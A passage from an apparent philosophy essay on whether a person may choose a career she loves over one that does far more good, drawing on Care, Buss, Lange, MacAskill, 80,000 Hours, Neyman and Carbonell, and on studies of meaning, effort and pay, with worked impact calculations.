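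Suppose Ana receives both offers at 22, after one summer in the museum's workshop. Care would tell her to take the records job because she could live either kind of life, other people's needs are urgent, and she has not yet invested much of herself in restoration. Buss, going by her later paper, would not say that Ana had a duty to take it, but would ask her to notice how lightly she was weighing the lives of people she would never meet. Buss would also warn her that being permitted to choose restoration is not a reason to choose it.

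Lange's argument gives the graduate very little support. He says that it presupposes an existing project, and that the value of one that has barely begun is difficult to judge. He does quote Cohen's remark that we have a reason not to destroy even a picture painted five minutes ago to use its pigment in a better one. A summer in the workshop might similarly give her some reason to continue. But if she has never worked on a broken jug and only hopes to love the work, she has no shared history with it to protect.

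By 45, Ana's figures have also changed. As in the earlier example of a long commitment, her museum work now does 30 units of good a year for others, and she would lose 10 by leaving. If she plans to retire at 62, she has 17 years left.

At 22: others would gain 40 × 100 = 4,000 units, and Ana would lose 40 × 4 = 160

At 45: others would gain 17 × 90 = 1,530 units, and Ana would lose 17 × 10 = 170

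She would sacrifice slightly more in total than at 22, for well under half the benefit. Care would probably still require her to go, since 1,530 units is a great deal of unmet need, but by now she would give up much more of herself.

Lange's argument finally applies to Ana, because she has more than twenty years of shared history with her craft. Scheffler held that it isn't wrong to ignore the reasons a project gives us. *Accounting for the Normative Force of Project-Dependent Reasons* (2025) argues that it is wrong simply to ignore such reasons once we have acknowledged them, which could strengthen Lange's argument. But Ana wouldn't be ignoring them if she thought hard about what restoration meant to her and decided that the vaccine programme mattered more.

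A justification that grows in this way is uncomfortable, because if Ana was wrong to choose the museum at 22, she seems to have earned the right to stay by doing the wrong thing for long enough. Lange could reply that later events often change what we ought to do, whatever we should have done earlier. That is true, but it gives Ana at 22 a reason to choose carefully, since if she had joined the vaccine programme and come to love it, the same argument would now support keeping that job.

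Buss says that people who build their habits around goals that take little account of others are likely to have a weak sense of solidarity. So the twenty years that make Ana's work precious to her may also have made it easier for her to forget the people she could have helped.

Lange doesn't say that Ana may stay until she retires, even if she is 45. He answers the worry that his view would stop people from ever improving with Cohen's remark that "we have reason to change slowly", and he accepts that his argument establishes no more than this. Ana could finish her current collection, train a successor and learn about vaccine records before leaving. If that took five years, other people would lose an expected 450 units from the delay.

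## Studies of meaningful work, pay and performance, 2008 to 2026

Ana's figures already include the risk that boredom would make her a worse records manager. Someone choosing a real job has to estimate that risk, and if it is large, the job that looks more useful may do no more good than the other. According to 80,000 Hours, enjoying one's work and having an impact are "often mutually supportive goals". If that is right, many people who choose work they love give up less good than they seem to, and some give up none.

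80,000 Hours argues that people are more likely to excel at a job they enjoy, and that those who sacrifice too much risk burning out. Even someone who cared only about impact should plan to keep contributing for a forty-year career. People who enjoy their lives and work will also find it easier to inspire others to help. The guide also claims that excelling at work that helps others makes it fulfilling. If anything, this last claim favours the records job, because it gives Ana some hope of coming to like it.

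### Effort on short tasks

Researchers have tested whether meaning affects effort by giving people the same dull task for the same pay and varying only how pointless it seemed. Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008), in *Man's search for meaning*, paid forty male Harvard undergraduates to assemble Lego figures, starting at $2 for the first and offering 11 cents less for each one after that. Half of the men saw their finished figures pile up on the desk. For the other half, an experimenter took each figure apart while the man was building the next one, then gave him the same pieces to build again. The first group built 10.6 figures on average and the second built 7.2, or 32% fewer.

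In another experiment, ignoring students' work discouraged them almost as much as destroying it. The 104 MIT students searched sheets of random letters for places where the letter s appeared twice in a row, again for steadily falling pay. Some wrote their names on the sheets, and the experimenter looked each sheet over and filed it. These students completed 9.0 sheets on average. Students completed 6.8 when the experimenter put the sheets on a pile without looking at them, and 6.3 when the experimenter shredded them immediately.

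*Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (Chandler and Kapelner, 2012) reports a similar experiment in a real labour market. Through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments, the researchers hired 2,471 workers in the United States and India to mark cells in medical images. The workers did not know they were in an experiment. The researchers thanked one group and told them they were helping to identify tumour cells. They gave a second group no explanation, and they told a third that their work would not be kept.

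Of the workers who knew the task's purpose, 80.6% finished at least one image, compared with 76.2% of those given no explanation and 72.3% of those whose results nobody would look at. Workers who knew the purpose were also about 23% more likely than those given no explanation to label five or more images, but they were not significantly more accurate. Accuracy fell only in the third group, by about 7 percentage points. Those workers had little reason to be careful, and afterwards they rated the task about as meaningful as the workers given no explanation did, so a loss of meaning may not explain their lower accuracy.

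Both teams used a much less demanding idea of meaning than Susan Wolf's. For Ariely and colleagues, work is meaningful if somebody acknowledges it or if it has some point, even one the worker doesn't care about. Ana's records job is meaningful by that definition, and it resembles the tumour task, since both are repetitive work for a good medical cause. Chandler and Kapelner's results so suggest that Ana would do more work on vaccine records because she knew what they were for. They don't show how well she would do a job that feels empty even though she approves of its purpose.

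The tasks were also very short. The worker who kept going longest on the images stopped after two hours and 35 minutes, and Chandler and Kapelner do not expect their results to apply to the choice of an occupation. Someone who is bored for years might get steadily worse at her job, or she might get used to the boredom. Having a manager and a reputation to worry about would also give her a reason to be careful even when she is bored.

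### Callings over a working life

Psychologists who study whole jobs often ask people whether their work is a calling. Thompson and Bunderson (2019), in *Research on Work as a Calling…and How to Make It Matter*, reviewed 84 articles on the subject and found 14 definitions of the word. Some researchers mean work that a person sees as her purpose in life, while others mean work she feels a consuming passion for.

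The best-established finding is that people with a calling are more satisfied with their jobs and their lives. Several studies also found that they were less likely to feel burnt out or to think about quitting, which fits 80,000 Hours' warning about burnout. The evidence on performance is much weaker, because only a handful of studies linked callings to better performance and all of them relied on workers' ratings of themselves. People who love their work may be poor judges of how well they do it. In one study in the review, music students with a calling judged their own talent less accurately than other students and were less willing to listen to discouraging career advice. In another, supervisors reported that workers with a calling did more to help the organisation beyond their formal duties. This is better evidence than self-ratings, but it does not measure how well people did their main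 job.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. People with a lot of energy may be more likely both to have a calling and to do well, whatever work they choose. Researchers have treated job satisfaction and low burnout as both results and causes of a calling. To test these possibilities, they would have to assign people at random to careers they loved or found empty and follow them for years, and nobody is likely to volunteer for such a study.

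In *Do what you love and you'll never work a day*, Tosti-Kharas, Dobrow and Kappes (2024) measured effort directly. Among 2,839 workers in an online marketplace, those with a stronger calling towards their work completed more of a fairly dull task and enjoyed it more. The difference in effort was especially large when everyone received a fixed payment. Paying people for each extra piece of work seems to have partly made up for a weak calling. If the same is true of longer jobs, the vaccine programme could get good work from Ana even if she doesn't love records, provided it could measure and reward that work.

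A calling can also make a job harder to bear. One study in Thompson and Bunderson's review found that burnout and post-traumatic stress were more closely linked among firefighters who had a stronger calling. Another described three ways animal shelter workers responded when the job challenged their sense of calling, two of which ended with the worker leaving the organisation. Ana's love of restoration therefore doesn't guarantee that she would last forty years at the museum.

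Other researchers found that people who felt they had a calling but could not follow it had more regret and lower life satisfaction. Ana would be one of these people if she took the records job, so 4 units a year may underestimate her loss. But this is evidence about how unhappy she would be, and she may still keep excellent records even if she regrets leaving the museum.

### What people give up for meaningful work

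Many people say they would accept lower pay for more meaningful work. *ME-Work*, an article about a questionnaire on meaning in work, cites a 2019 survey of over 22,000 employees in which 50% of the Germans and 62% of the Swiss said they would switch to a job with more meaning or social responsibility even if it paid less. In another survey, of more than 1,000 promising young scientists, entrepreneurs and politicians, 42% said they had already accepted a lower salary for a more meaningful job.

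Hu and Hirsh (2017), in *Accepting Lower Salaries for Meaningful Work*, asked 245 Americans to name two jobs they were capable of doing, one they would find meaningful and one they would not, and to give the lowest salary they would realistically accept for each. The averages were $32,666 for the meaningful job and $52,498 for the meaningless one. On average, a participant would take 32% less for the meaningful job, while a participant with children would take 28% less. Hu and Hirsh treat 32% as an upper limit because they asked people to compare two extremes.

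These salaries suggest that an extra $20,000 or so a year would make the average participant about as willing to do the meaningless job as the meaningful one. If Ana were typical and cared only about her own well-being, a pay rise of that size would remove her objection to the records job.

The participants disagreed a great deal about which jobs were meaningful. Of the jobs that one person listed as meaningful, 44% also appeared on someone else's list of meaningless jobs. Participants listed accountant as meaningless more often than any other job, though some people presumably enjoy accounting. A real vaccine programme might therefore find a records manager who would enjoy the work, and then other people would lose much less from Ana's refusal. Her case is hard partly because we have assumed that no such person is available.

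Hu and Hirsh also ran an experiment in which 303 people read a description of one of three jobs and named the lowest salary they would accept. Half first wrote about how the job might give them a sense of meaning. This lowered the average salary named for the job of lawyer from $65,039 to $51,444, but made no significant difference for the jobs of primary school teacher and delivery driver. Hu and Hirsh suggest that people may trade pay for meaning only once their income is high enough, but in their first study people from poorer households were willing to give up a similar percentage of pay.

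Hu and Hirsh then looked at surveys from 2005 and 2015 covering about 37,000 full-time workers in dozens of countries. Workers who found their jobs more meaningful were more likely to say they would turn down a job with quite a bit more pay. But Hu and Hirsh measured meaning by averaging workers' answers about whether their jobs were interesting, helped other people and were useful to society. Ana has to choose between an interesting job and a more useful one, and we can't tell from a measure that combines the two qualities which job she would prefer.

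These figures all concern what workers would give up themselves. If Ana took a pay cut to restore jugs, she would bear the loss, but when she turns down the records job, most of the loss falls on people who need vaccines. Hu and Hirsh did not ask how much of other people's good anyone would give up for a meaningful job. Still, if people would do what they say, their willingness to lose $20,000 a year shows that the wish for meaning is more than a passing preference.

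Zookeepers seem to make such sacrifices in practice. Bunderson and Thompson (2009), in *The call of the wild*, interviewed American keepers and then surveyed keepers from 157 zoos in the United States and Canada. Those with a sense of calling identified more with their work, found it more significant, and were more likely to see it as a moral duty and to give up pay, free time and comfort for it. In a news release from BYU, his university, Thompson said he was alarmed to find that keepers with a stronger calling earned less. He suggested that managers may pay them less because they know these keepers won't quit. Another possible explanation is that keepers who don't feel called leave when the pay is bad, so only the devoted ones remain in the worst-paid posts.

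Tosti-Kharas and colleagues saw a similar risk of exploitation in their results, since people with strong callings did more work even for no extra pay. This matters for Ana because a devoted worker can give up a lot without doing others much good. If the museum underpaid her because she would never leave, her sacrifice might pay for better care of the collection or just save the museum money, but neither would make up for the vaccinations.

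### Feeling useful and choosing useful work

Law, Antoniadis and colleagues (2026) give some reason to doubt that people can rely on their sense of how much good their work does. For *Impartial Intergenerational Beneficence Predicts Interest in High-Impact, Long-Term Oriented Careers*, they asked 750 American workers how well their jobs fitted longtermism, a philosophy that gives great moral weight to people in the far future. About a quarter of the workers were highly concerned about future generations, and their concern did not fade for more distant ones. This group rated their own jobs at 51 out of 100 on average, and the other workers rated theirs at 41.

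Law and colleagues then showed descriptions of the jobs to 450 other people, who rated the two groups' jobs almost equally, at 37 and 38. GPT-4o, a language model, gave them 17 and 18. The workers may have known something that the raters didn't, since a short description doesn't show whether someone is unusually good at a job. But Law and colleagues also suggest that people who care about the future may want to see their existing work as serving it. Ana could make the same mistake about restoration, so the more she loves the museum, the more carefully she should estimate the good it does.

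People who care about future generations report more interest in some useful careers. Law and colleagues analysed answers from 970 students at four American universities, 200 of whom had a high and lasting concern for future generations. These 200 rated their interest in global health at 52 out of 100, against 37 for the rest. Their interest in biosecurity and pandemic preparation, the field closest to Ana's records job, was also higher than that of the rest, but still low, at 33 against 23. The two groups did not differ significantly in their interest in nuclear security or in AI safety and policy. A student who is eager to work in global health may have no conflict between meaning and impact, and 80,000 Hours' claim could be true of her.

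The students expressed interest by moving a slider, without having to consider whether they could get the job, how many years of training it would take or what they would have to turn down. Law and colleagues took most of the careers on their list from 80,000 Hours, and they warn that the result may partly reflect a philosophy that the organisation and the concerned students share.

Researchers tried to change people's behaviour in an experiment with 816 adults. Half of the participants worked through a thought experiment about preventing harm to someone in the future. They then reported a stronger obligation to future people than the other half did (55 out of 100, compared with 41), but were no more likely to ask for free career resources, such as a guide or a session with an adviser. Participants who felt a stronger obligation did ask for slightly more of these resources, regardless of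 group. Requesting free resources takes much less commitment than changing jobs, so the experiment provides little evidence about what participants would do with a real job offer.

Job applications are closer to real choices. Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Most prioritized pay, location and workplace culture over ethical and social issues. The researchers also asked people to explain applications that conflicted with their stated concerns, such as applying to a company with military contracts despite strongly objecting to military uses of their work. Many said they wanted the money or saw no way to avoid unethical workplaces. The sample was small, and these people were deciding whether to avoid harm, not how much good to do. Still, their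 answers are a reason not to assume that students who express an interest in global health will go on to work in it.

### How far Ana's chances could fall

Suppose the 10% chance of success applies to a records manager who likes the work, and that Ana's dislike of it would lower her chance to 2%. The result would then be quite different.

Records job: 0.02 × 1,200 = 24 units a year

Gap over the museum job: 24 − 20 = 4 units a year

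Ana would lose 4 units of her own well-being by leaving the museum, which would cancel the gap. She could stay without giving her own interests any extra weight, and 80,000 Hours would be right that staying only appeared to sacrifice impact. But this would require her chance of success to fall by four-fifths. The largest effect of meaning on output in the experiments was a 32% drop in the number of Lego figures built. We can apply a drop of that size to Ana's choice, where M is again the weight she would have to give her own well-being to justify staying.

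| Fall in the chance of success | Chance of success | Expected impact of the records job | Loss to others if Ana stays | M needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 120 | 100 | 25 |
| 32% | 6.8% | 82 | 62 | 15 |
| 50% | 5% | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| 80% | 2% | 24 | 4 | 1 |

Even if boredom halved her chances, the records job would do three times as much good for others as the museum job. Her love of restoration could instead increase the good she did at the museum, through better work or by inspiring other people to help, but that good would have to rise from 20 units to 116 to close the original gap.

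The 32% is only a borrowed figure, and a programme's chance of success may not fall in proportion to one worker's effort. A slightly careless manager might do enormous damage if a single wrong record could ruin the whole programme, but her mood would hardly matter if success depended mainly on funding and politics. In the first kind of programme, the chance of success could fall by four-fifths, but Ana would need a specific reason to expect that, such as a history of serious mistakes in jobs that bored her.

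Burnout could also lower the figure. If Ana did the records job well for eight years and then became too ill to work again, she would do an expected 960 units of good for others, or 24 a year averaged over forty years. If she recovered and spent the remaining 32 years at the museum, the total would be 1,600. Both totals are far below the 4,800 units that forty healthy years in the records job would do, but above the 800 she would do by staying at the museum for all forty years. She might also suffer far more than 4 units a year from such a collapse, which would strengthen her case for refusing.

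A trial would help if the museum agreed to hold Ana's post. After a year in the records office, she would know much more about how boredom affected her work, and she would have lost about 4 units of well-being.

Disliking a job is much more likely to matter when the two jobs do similar amounts of good. Suppose a third employer offered Ana dull work that would do 26 units of good a year for others if she did it with enthusiasm. If boredom cut that by 32%, it would do fewer than 18 units, and the museum job would do more good. So how often 80,000 Hours is right depends largely on how much a person's job options differ in the good they do.

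## Estimates of a career's impact and ways to weigh it, 2011 to 2026

How much good Ana passes up depends on how much her options differ in impact, and effective altruists have argued since the early 2010s that such differences are often enormous. 80,000 Hours' career guide *This is your most important decision* claims that some of the paths open to one person probably have 10, 100 or even 1,000 times more impact than others. Care and Buss had asked whether someone may choose a career that does little for others. But if useful careers can differ a hundredfold, a nurse or charity worker who loves her job faces Ana's problem too, and she may be passing up far more than 100 units a year.

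### Three factors multiplied

80,000 Hours compares careers by multiplying three factors: how pressing the problem is, how large a contribution the path allows, and how well the path suits the person. A problem is more pressing if it is bigger or more neglected. The organisation estimates that climate change receives about 100 times more resources than efforts to prevent a pandemic worse than COVID-19. Contributions differ because someone who changes a policy can influence hundreds of times more resources than someone in a typical helping job. On personal fit, *Your most important decision* (2026), by 80,000 Hours' founder Benjamin Todd, cites a study of several fields in which the top 10% of performers made about half of the contributions.

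Someone who doubles all three factors does eight times as much good. 80,000 Hours' *Which careers help the most people?* gives the largest figure, 1,000, for a hypothetical case in which the problem is 100 times more pressing and the path allows ten times the contribution.

Mistakes also multiply. If Ana's guess for each of the three factors were double the true value, her answer would be eight times too high. And if she estimated the impact of fifty careers and picked the highest, she would probably pick one she had overestimated. 80,000 Hours accepts that this is a reason for scepticism, and that people can rarely find a path that is better on all three factors. It still thinks they can often find one with ten times the impact of what they are doing now, and sometimes over a hundred times.

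The difference between Ana's two jobs is small by these standards, since the records job does only six times as much good as the museum job. Suppose another job did more good than the records job, and that she would again lose 4 units by taking it.

| Good the other job does, compared with the museum job | Loss to others if Ana stays | M needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times (the records job) | 100 | 25 |
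| 10 times | 180 | 45 |
| 100 times | 1,980 | 495 |
| 1,000 times | 19,980 | 4,995 |

Even if she doubts the claim, the other job could have a much higher expected impact. If she thought there was a 10% chance that it did 100 times as much good as the museum job, and a 90% chance that it did the same amount, its expected impact would be almost 11 times as high. So it matters a great deal whether the evidence makes such chances reasonable.

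### Evidence for the spread

Most of that evidence concerns health programmes, not careers. In 2013 the philosopher Toby Ord analysed 2006 estimates of how much illness about 100 health programmes in developing countries prevented per dollar. The best were around 10,000 times as cost-effective as the worst and 50 times as cost-effective as the median. Todd's *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (80,000 Hours, 2023) found that the pattern mostly held in other data on health, American social policy, climate change and schooling in poorer countries, although the differences between British education programmes were much smaller.

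Todd thinks it is fairest to compare the best programmes with the mean, because that is what someone who picked a programme at random could expect. In Ord's data, the top 2.5% of programmes did 52 times as much good per dollar as the median but only 11 times as much as the mean. Some of the top estimates are also likely to be too high because of errors. After allowing for such problems, Todd guessed that the best measurable programmes in a field are usually 3 to 10 times as cost-effective as the mean. Including work that nobody can measure in advance might widen the gap by another factor of 2 to 10, but he had no data for this. He concluded that most people underrate these differences and that effective altruists may overrate them.

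The gaps are larger when the comparison crosses fields or countries. Happier Lives Institute's *The best charities to donate to* (2025) puts the average of its top five charities at about 1,000 times the typical charity in a high-income country. Much of this gap probably comes from helping very poor people instead of fairly rich ones. A post on an effective altruist forum, *We don't have evidence that the best charities are over 1000x...*, objects to applying Ord's results to charities in general, especially those that try to change complex systems or build political movements. The effects of such charities are hard to measure, so we can't assume they are small.

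Some readers of the post thought Todd's figures were too low. One pointed out that comparing the top 2.5% with the mean limits how large the ratio can be. The limit is 40, because if the best fortieth of programmes did all the good, they would average 40 times the mean. Todd agreed, in a discussion of *Data on how much solutions differ in effectiveness*, that the data leave out research and advocacy and so understate the spread.

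These figures apply less directly to choosing a job than to choosing where to donate. A donor can fund the best programme in the world, but Ana can work only for an organisation that will hire her, at a task she can do, and she adds only what the next applicant would not have done. The data make it plausible that some people have options that differ tenfold or more in how much good they do, but don't show that most people do.

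### Replaceability and earning to give

MacAskill based an argument about careers on the difference between money and labour. He imagines Sophie, a graduate who can work as a doctor in the developing world for $50,000 a year, or earn $150,000 in a lucrative career and give away two-thirds of it, leaving her the same amount to live on. MacAskill argues that Sophie would do far more good by donating, although most people would call the medical job the ethical one.

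Her donations could pay for a doctor to work in her place and for another charity worker. She could give to the most effective charity she knew of, but could work only where she had a job offer. If she changed her mind about which problem mattered most, she could redirect her donations much more easily than she could change profession.

His last argument is about replaceability. Suppose Sophie would save ten lives a week as a charity doctor. If she turned the job down, the charity would hire someone slightly less efficient, who might save nine. Her counterfactual impact, the difference she makes by taking the job, is therefore one life a week. But if she turned down the lucrative career, whoever took it would probably give very little away, so nearly all the good her donations would have done would be lost.

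MacAskill guessed that a typical graduate could fund two workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would otherwise have joined. He also guessed that half the good she would have done at the charity she joined would have happened without her. He considered both guesses conservative.

2 × 10 ÷ 0.5 = 40 times the difference

The same reasoning could explain Ana's 20 units. Her restoration might do 200 units of good a year, 180 of which another restorer would do if she didn't take the job. In practice, replacement is harder to account for. If the person who would have had Sophie's job does useful work elsewhere, Sophie's taking the job makes that work possible too, so her impact is more than one life a week. MacAskill acknowledges that the effects can be considerably more complex than in his example.

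The figure of 40 also assumes that the best charities need money more than staff. In 2011, 80,000 Hours introduced the term "earning to give" for taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the pay. It now treats this path "mostly as a baseline". Organisations that it surveyed and considered effective often said they would give up hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in donations to keep a key member of staff. One of its examples is a Google engineer named Jeff, who donated for ten years and then joined a project to detect new pandemics. He thinks he does much more good there than his donations to the project would have done.

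The most notorious example of earning to give is Sam Bankman-Fried, who planned to give away a fortune he had built on fraud. 80,000 Hours advises people not to take jobs that cause significant harm, however much they could donate. It is just as firm that people shouldn't earn to give if they wouldn't find it motivating. This is partly because unhappy people burn out, but the advice also shows that an organisation devoted to impact doesn't expect everyone to choose the career with the largest estimated impact.

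MacAskill ranks careers only by how much altruistic reason a person has to choose them. He finds it plausible that nobody can be morally obliged to make too great a personal sacrifice, but such a sacrifice would not change his ranking. Suppose Sophie loves medicine and would lose 4 units of well-being a year in finance, and that her medical job does 10 units of good for others while her donations from finance would do 400. To justify staying in medicine, she would have to give her own well-being 97.5 times as much weight as other people's. MacAskill's argument provides the estimate of 400 but leaves open whether she may give her own well-being that much weight.

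MacAskill challenges the idea that hating a job is always a sign of losing one's integrity. Friedrich Engels hated working at a capitalist firm but did it to support Karl Marx, and MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have. The example is convincing because communism was Engels's own project. Ana's project is restoration, which the records job would not advance. The example would fit her better if she had cared about vaccination for years and only disliked the paperwork.

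### Eighty lives without changing job

In 2026, Todd argued in 80,000 Hours' *3 evidence-based ways anyone can have a real impact* that anyone who can earn a graduate salary in a high-income country can save 80 lives over a career without changing jobs. Todd assumed that the graduate earns $77,000 a year before tax, the average for an American graduate over a career, and gives 10% to charities that can save a life for about $3,000.

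Donation: 10% × $77,000 = $7,700 a year

Lives saved: $7,700 ÷ $3,000 = about 2.6 a year

80,000 Hours rounds this down to two lives a year, or 80 over forty years. Without the rounding, the total would be 103. It also says that saving a life has typically cost between $3,000 and $5,000, and at $5,000 the total would be 62. GiveWell, the charity evaluator behind these costs, estimates that the $1.45 billion it directed to its current top charities from 2009 to 2024 will save about 340,000 lives. That is roughly $4,300 a life, or 72 lives for our graduate. *Which jobs help people the most?*, an earlier edition of the 80,000 Hours guide, used the same salary and the same 10% but estimated about 40 lives.

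Todd calls his figure a lower bound, which is too strong because it assumes that the graduate gives every year for forty years and that good charities can keep using extra money at about today's prices. Someone who stopped after ten years would save about 20 lives. A reader complained that such advice suits middle-class people without dependants, and Todd does say that people who need to take care of themselves and their families should do that first. Even so, saving 40 lives would be remarkable for someone who never left a job she loved.

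The figure looks even more striking when compared with medicine. In the EconTalk podcast interview *Making Your 80,000 Hours Count* (2026), Todd estimated that a doctor in Britain saves about one life every ten years, though he thought he could be wrong by a factor of ten. Rich countries already have so many doctors that one more makes little difference to people's health, and if one student turns down a place at medical school, another takes it. The host, the economist Russ Roberts, worried that this approach favours whatever we can measure. A doctor who takes a place someone else wanted may still be kinder to patients than that person would have been. The same worry applies to the 20 units for Ana's museum job, which may leave out benefits that nobody knows how to count.

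But Ana could also give away a tenth of her pay in the records job, so she can't simply add 80 lives to the museum job's total. The donation changes the gap between the two jobs only if she would give more from one than from the other.

### What a 10% weight means

A writer on an effective altruism forum invented a choice between two jobs to show that large estimates of impact can dominate a decision. The person choosing gives 45% of the weight to family, 45% to personal happiness and, like a tithe, 10% to doing good for others.

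| | Weight | Effective career | Office job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 45% | 3 | 9 |
| Happiness | 45% | 2 | 9 |
| Good for others, rated out of ten | 10% | 9 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | 3.15 | 8.2 |
| Weighted total if good for others scores 1,000 and 1 | | 102.25 | 8.2 |

With ratings out of ten, the office job wins easily. But the effective career does 1,000 times as much good, so the writer also calculated the totals using the impact itself instead of a rating. The effective career then wins by about 102 to 8.2, even though doing good still has a weight of only 10%.

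The weights can't show what the person cares about until we fix the scales, because each weight only sets how much a point on one scale counts compared with a point on another. In the last row, a point of happiness counts as much as 4.5 points of impact, and the effective career offers 999 more points of impact than the office job. We could just as well measure the same good in units a hundred times larger, so that the two jobs scored 10 and 0.01 for impact. The totals would then be 3.25 and about 8.1, and the office job would win again. The jobs and percentages are the same, but without consulting the chooser we have changed how much happiness we assume she would give up to save a life.

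Ratings out of ten hide the problem rather than avoid it, because they compress a thousandfold difference into nine points. A career that saves ten lives and one that saves a thousand might both earn a nine, so someone using the ratings would hardly notice the difference.

To choose sensible weights, a person has to decide how much of one thing she would give up for another. This is easier for Ana because her figures measure everyone's well-being in the same units. Suppose she gave 90% of the weight to her own well-being and 10% to other people's. The 4 units she would keep by staying at the museum would score 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and the 100 units others would gain from the records job would score 0.1 × 100 = 10, so she would have to leave the museum. A 90/10 split is an M of 9, and she needs an M of 25 to justify staying. A person can therefore favour herself very heavily, by most people's standards,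 and still find that the records job scores higher.

The forum writer accepted that the second calculation was not confused, but thought it assumed a demanding form of utilitarianism. The writer compared it with giving money, where someone who has promised 10% need not give more just because a charity turns out to be very effective. But "10%" means different things in the two cases. Promising a tenth of one's income limits how much one gives up, which a 10% weight does not do if the good done can grow without end.

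### Neyman's ellipse

Eric Neyman, a graduate student in theoretical computer science, graphed the conflict in *My bargain with the EA machine* (2022), when he was about to spend a year trying out careers. He imagined each possible career as a point, with the horizontal axis showing how much good it would do and the vertical axis showing how good it was by his own considered values, which included his own happiness and some concern for others. The two were loosely correlated, so the points formed a tilted ellipse.

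Neyman then asked readers to imagine a button that would make them always choose the action with the most impact, even at great personal sacrifice. He believed many of the effective altruists he knew would press it, but he would not. For someone eager to press it, the ellipse would be nearly a straight line, since whatever did more good would also be better by that person's own values.

Without the movement, he would probably have become a professor in a field that did little good. That career was fairly high on his graph but not at the highest point, because he cared about impact and enjoyed effective altruists' company. From the highest point, the edge of the ellipse curves down to the point furthest right, which he called "impactful toil". Along this edge, known as the Pareto frontier, he could do more good only by accepting a career worse by his own values. He imagined bargaining over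 his career with the movement's institutions, the "EA machine" of his title. They could offer him friends, good working conditions and money in return for impact, but he would accept only if he ended up higher on the graph than he would have as a professor.

He worried more about coming to want a miserable job than about agreeing to one. After a year among people who cared above all about impact, he might stop valuing other things, and then nothing would keep him from the far right of the graph. So he listed things he cared about, to keep checking that he still did: his family and friends outside the movement, puzzles, time in nature, and statistical analysis of trivial subjects such as marble racing.

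This fear complicates the hope that Ana would come to love the records job. If she took the job and lost interest in restoration, she might be content, but when choosing she could reasonably regard that change as a loss. Neyman, however, did not object to caring more about impact, only to caring less about everything else.

A reader suspected that the graph understated how much good people give up by choosing enjoyable work. When he drew a similar ellipse, enjoyable work did only about 30% less good than toil, but when he stretched the horizontal axis to reflect how much careers might differ in impact, it did 100 times less. He concluded that people must either give their own lives an extremely high weight or let impact guide every decision. Neyman replied that he did behave as if he gave his own life an extremely high weight, though he was uncomfortable endorsing it. Another reader answered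 that careers may differ much less in expected impact than in actual impact, because people can't tell in advance which ones will succeed. That is a good reason to distrust the most stretched graph, but it doesn't justify the original one.

Someone else suggested drawing curves through careers that a person would find equally acceptable. When her life was going well, she would trade a good deal of enjoyment for more impact. As it got worse, she would demand more impact for each further loss, down to a floor below which no amount of good would persuade her to go. She would choose the point where the frontier touched the best of these curves. In Ana's terms, M would be small while the person was thriving and rise without limit as she approached the floor. This fits common judgements about small and large sacrifices better than a single multiplier does. But height on the graph would have to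 measure only how good the career was for her. Neyman's measure already included his concern for others, so trading height for impact on his graph would count that concern twice.

In a later comment, Neyman said that he had been lucky. Real options are scattered points rather than a filled-in ellipse, and one of his, a job at the AI safety research group ARC Theory, was in the top right corner. The work fascinated him and was about the most useful he could do, so he never had to choose between the two ends of the frontier. Ana has only two points, and neither is in that corner. Neyman's model can help her describe the choice and notice if her values shift, but he was working out what he wanted rather than what he owed to other people.

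### Fixing a share in advance

Some effective altruists decide in advance how much to give so that they don't have to weigh each choice. In the 80,000 Hours guide to balancing impact and enjoyment, the writer says he gives away 10% of his income and does whatever makes him happiest with the rest and with most of his free time. He isn't sure this is the best balance, but it saves him from reconsidering the question every day. He also makes doing good the top goal of his career, so he has less freedom to put his own enjoyment first when choosing work than when choosing how to spend his free time.

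Others follow the 10% rule and take whatever job they like. Over 10,000 people have pledged at least a tenth of their income through Giving What We Can. Todd said in the EconTalk interview that his mother thought giving this much would be a real hardship, but would not have worried if he had become a teacher and earned perhaps a third as much. People who want to help often give up money, and sometimes work they would prefer, to enter a helping profession, when donating might require less sacrifice and do more good.

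Ana could also commit a fixed share of her career to the records office. 80,000 Hours points out that ten years in a job with 100 times the impact would do as much good as 1,000 years in the original one, leaving thirty years to spend however one liked. Ten years at the records office and thirty at the museum would do an expected 1,800 units of good for others, compared with 800 for forty years at the museum and 4,800 for forty at the records office. Her own loss would be 40 units instead of 160. Each further year at the records office would still gain others 25 units for every unit she lost, so anyone who thinks she shouldn't refuse that ratio will want her to stay longer.

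Ana could do the same good by giving money, with a much smaller loss to her own well-being. Suppose that saving a life is worth 1,000 units, as in the earlier example of the $10,000 donation, and costs $4,300. Ana could then do 100 units of good for about $430. If she stayed at the museum and gave that much more each year than she would have given from the records office, other people would be no worse off. If the gift lowered her well-being by 0.43 units, rather than the 4 she would lose by taking the job, then justifying a refusal to give would require an M of about 233, compared with 25 for refusing the job. Anyone who thinks the right M lies between those figures should conclude that Ana may keep her work but must give the money.

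On these assumptions, giving away a tenth of a $50,000 salary would do more than 1,100 units of good a year. Even if saving a life were worth only 100 units, the gift would do about 116, still more than the gap between the jobs. A strict consequentialist would say that she should make the gift and also take the records job, and the 10% rule doesn't explain why she shouldn't. Like the fixed share of time that Scheffler rejected, the 10% doesn't depend on how much others need or how little she would lose by giving another 1%, so someone who adopts the rule still needs a reason to stop there.

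## Carbonell and Cholbi on the freedom to choose a career, 2013 to 2020

Ana might take the records job, become good at it and still long for the museum. Carbonell denies that she would then be free to leave whenever she liked, because other people would depend on her skills. Most people would probably say that she would be free to, since she had no duty to take the job in the first place.

### Three principles about careers

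Carbonell starts from three principles that she thinks many people accept. One of these, Life Path Freedom, holds that morality doesn't require us to follow the morally best career or life path open to us. She deliberately keeps this principle weak. We may still have very good reasons to choose the best path, other people may criticise us if we don't, and we may have to choose one that is at least minimally decent.

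Her second principle, Quit at Any Time, is that we may leave a career whenever we like, other things being equal. It doesn't strictly follow from the first, but without it, anyone who had chosen the best career would have to stay in it. The third, the Burden of Expertise, is that people have some obligations because of their knowledge, skills or experience.

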